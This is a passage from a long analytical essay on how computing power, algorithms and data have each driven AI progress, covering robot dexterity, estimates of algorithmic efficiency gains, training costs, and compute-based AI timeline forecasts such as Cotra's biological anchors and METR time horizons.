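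Brooks also objects that developers usually train robots to follow a policy, a rule that maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. He suspects that people instead follow a plan made of subtasks and adjust it by touch as they go. He has less evidence for this than for the importance of touch, and a network trained on long enough sequences might learn to plan anyway.

His colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes, gives a fairer account of what learning has achieved. An operator guides a robot hundreds of times through the same 10-to-30-second activity, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. This has worked for folding towels and T-shirts, which earlier methods handled badly because cloth can crumple in countless ways. The folding requires only a simple pinch and precision of one to three centimetres. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a dress shirt with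 one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

Researchers who train robots on large datasets have evidence against the pessimistic view. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π<sub>0.5</sub>, a model that let two-armed wheeled robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only about 400 hours of that data came from mobile robots doing household work, and the rest came from other robots and the web. Later that year the company Generalist reported a scaling law for its model GEN-0, whose error fell predictably as it trained on more of a 270,000-hour manipulation dataset. These results suggest that robots can gain from more data much as language models did. They don't settle the dispute about fingers, because the robots running π<sub>0.5</sub> had two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch.

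Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in everyday use may improve markedly by 2036 but will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". At the start of 2026 he listed what humanoid robots still lacked, including batteries that last for hours and the ability to get up after a fall or handle small objects with several fingers. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But he cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several founders of humanoid companies said their own products were overhyped.

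### Data, sensors, training compute or algorithms

Remotely operated robots are a direct test of the sufficiency claim, because a human brain controls them. If brain-level computing power were all that robots lacked, remotely operated ones would be as dexterous as people. They are much clumsier, because the operator feels little or nothing through the robot's hands and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Part of the lag therefore comes from hands and sensors, and faster computers can't remove it.

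Another part comes from control. Brooks reports that makers' plans for humanoids in customers' homes all involved a remote operator, which makes sense only if a person can do more with the same body than the robot's own software can. Training compute is probably not the main limit on control. Moravec's factory computers, at 1,000 times a robot's power, would perform 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second if the robot matches the brain. In 100 days, one would perform about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about one and a half times Chinchilla's training compute. Outside estimates for GPT-4.5 are more than 200 times the factory computer's total. Companies could train robots on that scale if they had enough suitable data.

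Robot developers can't get the data as easily as language-model developers did. Robots could generate their own by reinforcement learning, but physical practice is slow. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a language model attempted each of about 53,000 problems 16 times. If each attempt were a 30-second task for a robot, a single robot would need 294 days of nonstop work to make them all, not counting the time to put everything back in place. Simulated practice is much faster, and reinforcement learning has produced humanoids that dance and somersault. Brooks says they can do this only on the kind of floor they practised on. Coping with a slippery towel or an unfamiliar door handle is a different problem.

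The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either. Generalist's 270,000 hours of data are about six times the waking life of a nine-year-old, who according to Brooks can do almost everything a delivery driver does except carry the heavier packages. The child has a better body, a sense of touch, and whatever evolution has built in. Robots probably need better learning methods as well as better sensors, but nobody has given a learning system a child's sensory experience to find out how much each contributes.

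The comparison with animals damages the sufficiency claim more than the comparison with people does, because the hardware has been available for longer. Moravec estimated that imitating a gram of a rat's brain would take 50,000 MIPS. The 2017 graphics card was about 200 times as fast, counting one FLOP as one instruction. Yet in January 2026 Brooks had seen no laboratory demonstration of a home robot that could find its way through a cluttered house and manage even a single step. Nearly ten years of cheap, rat-level hardware have not produced a robot with a rat's general competence. Nobody has spent anything like the money that went into language models on building one, so more effort might still succeed. But that effort has to come after the hardware, and it may take longer than a decade.

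### Why written work fell before manual work

Moravec used evolution to explain why reasoning would be easier than movement for machines. In *The Universal Robot* he wrote that rational thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that the brain is not well organised for it. AI's mathematical results in 2026 and the slow progress of robot hands both fit this account.

But evolutionary age and computing power do not explain why machines learned language so early. Moravec had ranked social interaction with locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the last abilities that machines would master, yet machines learned to hold a conversation years before they could clear a cluttered table.

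The difference in data better explains why language models have advanced faster than robots. People have written down an enormous amount of what they say to each other, and computers can copy that text exactly. Hand movements leave no such record, and even film of them doesn't capture the forces involved. A text model also needs no body, and developers can test millions of its answers without breaking anything.

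Moravec forecast four generations of robots, with human reasoning coming last, but AI developed in the opposite order. In the publisher's description of *Mind Children*, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, mobility is "the critical factor" and a computer rooted to one place is doomed to static iterations. Language models reached advanced mathematics without first acquiring a lizard's sense of space. They learned from text, which is largely a record of the conscious surface of thought that Moravec had accused McCarthy of relying on. They needed vast computing power, as Moravec would have expected, but they ran on stationary computers.

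## Compute, algorithms and data: comparing the cases

Robot developers have had fast computers for years but lack training data, whereas language-model developers had a ready-made supply of text but had to wait for computers that could use it. The table shows what compute, algorithms, data and built-in knowledge contributed to each of the seven cases, and which claims each case supports or weakens.

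| Case | Compute | Algorithms | Data | Built-in knowledge | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Ten times as much went with about 240 more Elo points | Tree search, then learning from self-play | Programs make their own games | The rules; chess shortcuts still help Stockfish | Supports pacing in chess, less so in Go; mostly supports method |
| Image recognition | About 44% of the gain from AlexNet to 2020 | About 44% | About 12% | Convolution helped until datasets grew large | Partly supports pacing; supports narrow method |
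| Transformer | Larger budgets widened its lead over the LSTM | Attention, which suits parallel chips | Same text as its rivals | Less than in an LSTM; hybrids restore some | Mixed on pacing; weakly supports method |
| GPT-3 | 1,400-fold range across eight models | Almost unchanged from GPT-2 | 300 billion tokens, too few for its size | Little from designers, much from human text | Supports pacing for prediction error; supports narrow method, not wide |
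| GPT-4.5 and the slowdown | About ten times GPT-4's, by outside estimates | A backlog of improvements may explain the surge of 2026 | New text ran short | No clear change | Weakens pacing on timing; no test of method |
| Reasoning models | Little at first for reinforcement learning, then tenfold growth | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | Models make attempts, people supply problems | Tests and checkers | Mixed on pacing; supports narrow method |
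| Robots | Cheap rat-level chips since 2017 | Imitation handles simple grips | Scarce, with almost no record of touch | No fair comparison yet | Weakens sufficiency and pacing |

GPT-3 comes closest to succeeding through computing power alone, but OpenAI also relied on a three-year-old design and on text that people had spent decades writing. GPT-5 is closer to the opposite extreme. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company focused on the later training stages of a smaller model. It also reports that, on some tests, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the transformer had.

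The cases differ most in where the training data come from and how easily a program can judge success. A Go program plays its own games and the rules determine the winner, so more processors mean more data. Mathematics works in a similar way once a pretrained model can solve some of the problems. In pretraining, the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so no labels are needed, but the supply of text is finite. A robot developer has neither advantage. If a robot is learning to hang a shirt, somebody has to look at the shirt to see whether it hangs properly, and each attempt has to happen in real time.

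These differences explain better than computing power does why AI overtook people at some tasks before others. They also make compute and data harder to separate. Epoch AI leaves two versions of AlphaGo out of its trend for training compute because most of their compute went into simulating games. DeepMind was in effect using compute to generate data. Robot developers can do the same only to the extent that their simulators are realistic.

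### Why a share of the credit has no unique value

It is hard to say what percentage of AI progress came from compute, because gains from compute and better methods multiply. Suppose training compute grows 100-fold and better methods make its use ten times more efficient. Effective compute then rises from 1 to 1,000. The extra compute alone would have added 99, and the better methods alone would have added 9. The remaining 891 depend on both.

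| Way of counting | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|
| Add the compute first, then the better methods | 10% |
| Add the better methods first, then the compute | 99% |
| Average the two orders | 55% |
| Compare logarithms | 67% |

All four figures describe the same events, so "80% from compute" means little without an explanation of how the share was calculated. Studies often use logarithms because the shares then don't depend on which factor is counted first. But this requires each factor to be the same size whatever the size of the other, which isn't true of scale-dependent improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this problem for economic models in which algorithms and compute enter only as a product. Such models treat a tenfold gain in one as equivalent to a tenfold gain in the other.

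Some inventions, as Patel and Han noted, matter mainly because they make large training runs possible. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* gives the example of optimizers, the methods for adjusting a network's parameters. Many optimizers fail in large runs, and developers could scale up only once they had a better one, Adam, along with careful training schedules and reliable infrastructure. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) takes a similar view of network design, disputing the common idea that researchers just look for tweaks that lower the error a little. Experiments on small models would show hardly any gain from designs that matter mainly because they make larger runs possible.

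A compute efficiency gain also doesn't measure the best result anyone can reach. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that the compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the top score stays at 75%.

### Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known attempt to divide the credit. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their errors on standard collections of text. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which parameters and training text become more effective every year. In simplified notation,

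*L* = *A* / (*N e*<sup>*at*</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + *B* / (*D e*<sup>*bt*</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

where *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. The formula treats a newer model as if it were larger and had more text than it really did.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares around 90 variants of its statistical model by how well each predicts the performance of language models left out of the fit. In the preferred variant, the compute needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend gives the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that later studies have tried to explain. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training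 compute accounts for 58% of that growth.

Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor lowered the error between particular pairs of models, averaging over all possible orders of the factors. The last column is the sum of their figures for more effective use of parameters and text.

| Improvement | Larger models | More text | Better methods or better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
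| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

They summarise such results as 60–95% of the improvement coming from compute and 5–40% from algorithms. The compute share includes the gains from using more text, since processing more text takes more compute. If text is counted separately, compute gets only about half the credit for the improvement from 2012 to GPT-3.

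The 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never observed even a 10,000-fold gain between two models in their data. They estimate a 7.2-fold gain from the transformer alone, whereas Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352-fold. The figures differ partly because Ho and colleagues' formula assumes the transformer lowers the error by a fixed proportion, so it can't capture an advantage that grows with compute.

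### Whitfill's criticism

Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that all developers are equally good in any one year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ, and that they choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

A company with good enough methods can beat its rivals with a modest dataset, and if it only wants to be ahead, it has no reason to collect more. Large datasets then tend to belong to developers with weaker methods, so extra data seems to help very little in the records. The fitted formula therefore overstates how much of the fall in errors came with the passing of time, which is taken to mean better algorithms. The bias is reversed if the companies with the best methods also have the most data.

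Whitfill simulated both situations using the real dataset sizes and dates, and set the true improvement at 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when good methods coincided with small datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they coincided with large ones (a correlation of 0.5). Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Estimates of β, the exponent for training text, suggest that the real bias is large. Whitfill puts β at about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress has β in its denominator, so it might be nine times too high. If the whole rate were divided by nine, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

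The threefold figure is too low, since Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer in small experiments, without any improvement in data. The two values of β also come from different formulas. Ho and colleagues mostly left out the unavoidable error, which tends to make fitted exponents smaller, though they report that including it doesn't change the estimated rate of progress in practice. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and accepts that the exponents could differ for many reasons.

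The objection still applies to almost every estimate based on published models, and nobody knows the direction of the bias. It also fits the history of Go, where spending on hardware followed new methods. Better algorithms therefore caused some of the growth in compute, an effect that cannot be measured by dividing progress into separate shares for compute and algorithms. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

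### How fast software improves each year

Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho defines "software progress" as the gain in compute efficiency from better algorithms and data combined. His best guess, including the later training stages, is about 10-fold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

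This range is too wide to settle whether compute or software contributed more. If training compute grows fivefold a year, compute accounts for 41% of their combined growth, measured in logarithms, on Ho's best guess, 70% at the low end and 29% at the high end.

The higher estimates come mainly from newer models and broader tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale of ability, then estimates how much less compute newer models need to reach the same level. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, fits a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. This measures how little compute developers need to match an existing level of ability, often by training a small model on the output of a larger "teacher". In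 an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by the researcher Steven Byrnes, gives a much lower figure because it counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's scaling advice, these improvements have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten since 2018.

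| Estimate | Gain a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3-fold | Core learning algorithms since 2018 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | Public designs and datasets, small models, 2019–2025 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | 10-fold | All training stages |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

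The same progress can also be counted twice, once as algorithms and once as compute. Byrnes imagines a developer whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, coordinating them slows each one down, and the figure drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes the new chips run at 60% has already counted it as compute. Byrnes suspects that this double counting partly explains the fourfold yearly gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025.

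*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) explains how software can improve quickly while compute still determines which developers lead. The compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by up to 8,000-fold over the sample period. Algorithms shared by all developers accounted for only a 7.5-fold reduction, and some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. But the study attributes progress at the frontier mainly to larger training runs. Its results don't extend to reasoning models, where the case for compute is weaker.

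### Better data or better algorithms

Many of these estimates count better data as better algorithms, because either cleaner text or a better way of learning from it could reduce the amount of text a model needs. Beren Millidge argues that data deserve most of the credit. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's larger datasets, which cover the tasks people test, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Companies' spending on data fits this account. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

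Patel and Han's gains between 2019 and 2025, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from models, support Millidge, though only at small scale. These would multiply to 44-fold, but the two improvements together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The gains overlap, so here too each one's share depends on the order in which we count them. On a logarithmic scale, data account for most of the joint gain in either order, 92% if we count them first and 52% if we count models first.

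Data selection still matters in much larger runs, though larger models might depend on it less. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from models with 8 billion parameters that Nvidia trained on a trillion tokens each. By the usual rule, each run took about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest. With the same budget, the average score on ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1 depending on the dataset. That spread is larger than the gain from the paper's change in network design, although this is a comparison with only one design change.

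The paper also reports that a model trained on a piece of knowledge repeated word for word, even 100 times, often couldn't use it to answer questions unless the training text also expressed it in other ways.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of measure. Patel and Han used mostly multiple-choice tests, which favor models trained on text that resembles exam material. Gundlach and colleagues used prediction error, and the design changes they studied account for 3,360-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, leaving less than sevenfold for data and everything else. Better data could therefore matter a great deal for test scores and much less for prediction error on ordinary text. Another reservation, from Anson Ho, is that some studies try to exclude models trained on other models' output and still find very fast progress.

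Data and algorithms can also depend on each other. A collection of mathematics problems with known answers was much less useful for training before developers had a reinforcement learning method that could use it. When one model writes training text for another, the improvement in the data comes partly from the computation used to produce it, as with the positions that Leela evaluated for Stockfish.

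The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a sense of how hardware, algorithms and data combine. According to Byrnes, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He presents this as a rough check and says he has no experience training language models.

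### Cheaper chips, larger budgets and longer runs

Moravec and Sutton both expected computing power to grow because its price would fall. The price has fallen, but most of the growth in training compute has come from spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. If both figures describe the same runs, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for 78% of the growth and cheaper computation for 22%.

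Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into its physical causes.

| Cause | Growth a year | Share of growth (logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

More chips and longer runs both cost money, so by this calculation spending also contributed about three-quarters. Runs cannot keep getting longer as they have. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the recent trend continues, leading developers will reach that limit around 2027.

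AI chip performance per dollar rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Sutton's doubling every eighteen months equals 59% a year, which is within that range, but Moravec's yearly doubling is far above it. At 49% a year, falling prices take four years to increase compute by as much as leading developers have increased it each year.

Moravec had dismissed extra spending because it adds computing power only linearly. But spending has grown exponentially, and faster than prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This is compatible with the pacing claim, which concerns how much computing power researchers have, not how they got it. It weakens Sutton's explanation of the bitter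 lesson, which relies on falling prices, because they explain only about a quarter of the recent growth in computing power. The rest depended on investors, who could see that earlier systems had worked.

### Brooks on energy, cost and slowing chips

Three of Brooks's objections in 2019 concerned the cost of computation. He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. This has not happened to AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI, or a doubling about every fourteen months. It costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance.

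Brooks correctly foresaw that chip designers would respond by building chips specialised for neural networks. But he expected every new machine-learning problem to require new hardware, and transformers work for text, images and much else, so the same chips can serve all of them. Hooker's worry about ideas that don't suit those chips is a stronger version of this objection.

He was right that training leading models would become too expensive for universities. The largest data centres now approach a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. He called this an unsustainable way to make progress, but companies have sustained it for seven years so far. People outside those companies have also gained more than he expected. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, although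 much of the progress in the highest scores came from more expensive models. Epoch AI reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card match leading models within a year. Universities can therefore study abilities that leading models had a year earlier, even though they cannot afford to train the next leading models themselves.

Epoch AI estimated that energy made up only 2–6% of development costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. That figure does not measure emissions, however, and Brooks's concern about carbon has become more pressing as data centres have grown.

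His point about power is strongest for robots. In 2019 he put the power use of a self-driving car's computers at about 2,500 watts and the human brain's at 20. A car can carry such a computer, but in a humanoid robot it would drain a two-kilowatt-hour battery in 48 minutes, even without the power needed for movement. A robot could send the work to a data centre, but then it would depend on a fast and reliable connection for tasks such as catching an object.

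Brooks's own lesson was to count the total cost of a solution, including human ingenuity. As a rough count, Epoch AI estimates that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing GPT-4 and similar models, and research staff made up 29–49%.

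## Forecasting AI timelines from computing power

If computing power, algorithms and data all contributed to past progress, a forecast based on computing power has to assume something about the other two. The bitter lesson doesn't supply those assumptions. It predicts which methods will win as computation grows, and a forecaster who wants a date has to add several premises:

1. Computing power will keep growing at a known rate.
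2. A known amount of it is enough for the ability in question.
3. When that amount becomes affordable, people will have the methods and data to use it.
4. Progress in AI will not itself change the growth rates in the meantime.

Sutton defends only the first, by pointing to falling prices, which explain about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to use computing power to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. According to Epoch AI's visual guide, her method treats compute as the key bottleneck. It estimates when developers will be able to afford the compute needed to train TAI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defines TAI on his blog, Cold Takes, as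 AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". He mainly has in mind systems that could do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

Like Moravec, Cotra started from the brain. Her central estimate was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and she assumed that an artificial system would need about ten times as much. She then estimated what Moravec had left out, the computation needed to train such a system. In her main approach,

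training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example are how long a system must act before anyone can tell how well it did. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second and, purely for illustration, 10<sup>14</sup> examples, training requires 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP if each example lasts a second, 9 × 10<sup>34</sup> if it lasts a day, and 3 × 10<sup>37</sup> if it lasts a year.

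Other anchors instead use the total computation performed by a biological process. A brain that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. All the brains in evolutionary history performed more than 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She combined the weighted estimates with projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

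The lowest of these totals already looks too low. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about twenty times the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that a brain performs in 32 years, and GPT-4 could not do a scientist's job.

### Why the 2052 date was too late

In its simplest form, the calculation of a date is

years = log(required compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth)

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the distance at twelve orders of magnitude, starting from the roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of 1.3. In 2025, John Crox checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data and found 10.7-fold growth, with algorithms contributing a factor of 3. The table shows how each correction changes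 the simple formula.

| Assumption | Growth a year | Years for 10<sup>12</sup>-fold growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study | 4.7-fold | 18.0 | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Compute also grows as fast as it really did | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Cotra's own median is ten years later than the first row, partly because in her full model spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the later model, it gave 2030.

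On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error in the growth rate. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress towards matching AlexNet's accuracy, a target that had become easy by 2019. She then lowered their rate of algorithmic progress further, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. She acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her forecast treated compute as the bottleneck, and it failed mainly because it underestimated software progress.

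Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 in 2022. In early 2026 Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thought her latest estimate was probably in the 2030s.

Alexander is encouraged that correcting two growth rates produces a date of 2030, which people now find plausible. This only weakly supports the method, because the date matches what many forecasters currently expect rather than something that has happened. Nobody has yet tested the estimate that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP are required.

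### How the date depends on the requirement

If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it would have increased by a factor of about 10<sup>6</sup> and would still need to grow by nearly 10<sup>6</sup> to reach Cotra's average requirement. The table shows how long it would take to close a slightly smaller gap and three others, assuming that training compute grows at its historical rate of 4.1-fold a year and software improves at either of two rates from the estimates compared earlier.

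| Required growth in effective compute | Compute only (4.1-fold) | With 3-fold software growth | With 10-fold software growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>3</sup> | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 10<sup>5</sup> | 8.2 years | 4.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 13.1 years | 7.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 19.6 years | 11.0 years | 7.4 years |

Each additional factor of ten in the requirement adds 1.6 years in the first column and 0.6 in the last. The biological totals run from 10<sup>24</sup> to over 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, a range that shifts the date by 26 years at the slowest rate and ten at the fastest. For a fixed gap of 10<sup>5</sup>, Ho's whole range for software growth, 2- to 50-fold a year, puts the date between 2.2 and 5.5 years from now, so the requirement is the larger uncertainty.

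A forecaster who doesn't know how fast software improves also doesn't know how much effective compute has already grown, or how much further it has to grow. If software had improved 2-fold a year since 2020, it would have multiplied effective compute by 64 in six years. At 50-fold a year, the increase would have been more than ten billion-fold.

The slow column is also financially unrealistic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. If such spending grew 3.5-fold a year, as training costs have, it would reach about $2 trillion a year after 3.1 years, $12 trillion after 4.6 and several times the world's yearly output after 8.2. Extra computing power can close a gap of 10<sup>5</sup> on this schedule only if software also improves quickly.

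The formula multiplies the two growth rates, which assumes that software improves at the same pace whatever happens to training compute. Scale-dependent improvements violate this assumption. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year because training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Suppose this is part of a measured 3-fold annual growth in software efficiency, so that everything else contributes 1.84-fold. If developers could then no longer afford larger training runs, software would take 18.9 years to close a gap of 10<sup>5</sup>, but a forecaster who treated the two rates as independent would expect it to take 10.5 years.

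Ho doubts that scale-dependence explains the most recent progress, because models improved without much growth in training compute in the year before he wrote. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, software progress would slow less when compute growth slows, unless the value of better data also depends on scale.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. The brain shows roughly how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers use different designs, so they could need more or less than the brain does, and the amount they need falls as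 they learn.

Yudkowsky compared this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. Most neurons fire well under 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps in the same second, which may let it do some of the same tasks with far fewer operations.

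Yudkowsky's essay is an imaginary debate whose first opponent is Moravec in 1988, predicting strong AI for about 2010. This is unfair to the real Moravec, who gave that date for a supercomputer with the brain's computing power and expected humanlike ability decades later. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the hardware forecast was nearly exact, giving the actual year as 2008. The imagined Moravec answers that even an error of three orders of magnitude would shift the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky replies that if hardware with the brain's computing power were nearly enough, existing supercomputers should already be better at matching the agility and vision of spiders, and the record of robots since then supports him.

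Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms but still defends Cotra. He argues in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that her framework is useful for setting bounds on the date. For example, the estimate of evolution's total computation can serve as an upper bound. If researchers could get human-level AI by a search as wasteful as evolution, and that much compute became affordable this century, then human-level AI would probably arrive this century even without a better method, and a better method would only bring the date forward.

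Cotra's estimate has held up well as a limit on how late AI might arrive, because nothing since 2020 suggests that AI will need more computation than evolution used. But it was much less useful for judging how soon AI might arrive, since it gave only a 10% chance by 2031. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research blamed this partly on the model's use of single fixed values for algorithmic progress and falling compute prices, which made it overconfident.

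Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He said nobody could graph progress in knowledge, and that was what Cotra got most wrong. He also expected a new paradigm to make calculations like hers obsolete. Alexander judges that this had not happened by early 2026, because the scaling laws had mostly held. Reasoning models are a partial exception, because an extrapolation of pretraining compute would have missed the improvement they brought. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore stronger against precise dates than against using compute to forecast at all.

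### Forecasting from the length of tasks

Many newer forecasts extrapolate from what models can do, without reference to the brain. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this horizon doubled every 7 months on METR's original estimate, but about every 3.5 months for more recent models. These rates equal 3.3-fold and roughly 10-fold growth a year.

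To get a date, a forecaster still has to choose the horizon at which something important happens. Alexander cites a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI could seriously start improving itself once its horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. Growing from an eight-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or 31 months on the slow trend and 15 on the fast one. Reaching three working months takes 42 months on the slow trend and 21 on the fast one.

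These forecasts include every improvement that affects what models can do, such as better data, new training methods and longer reasoning, so they don't need a separate estimate of software growth. But they don't explain why the trend holds and can't predict when it will change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked which best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A forecast made in 2023 by extrapolating the older trend would have underestimated later progress.

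### AI that speeds up AI research

The fourth premise, that AI does not change the growth rates, is now the most doubtful. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research and development (R&D). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

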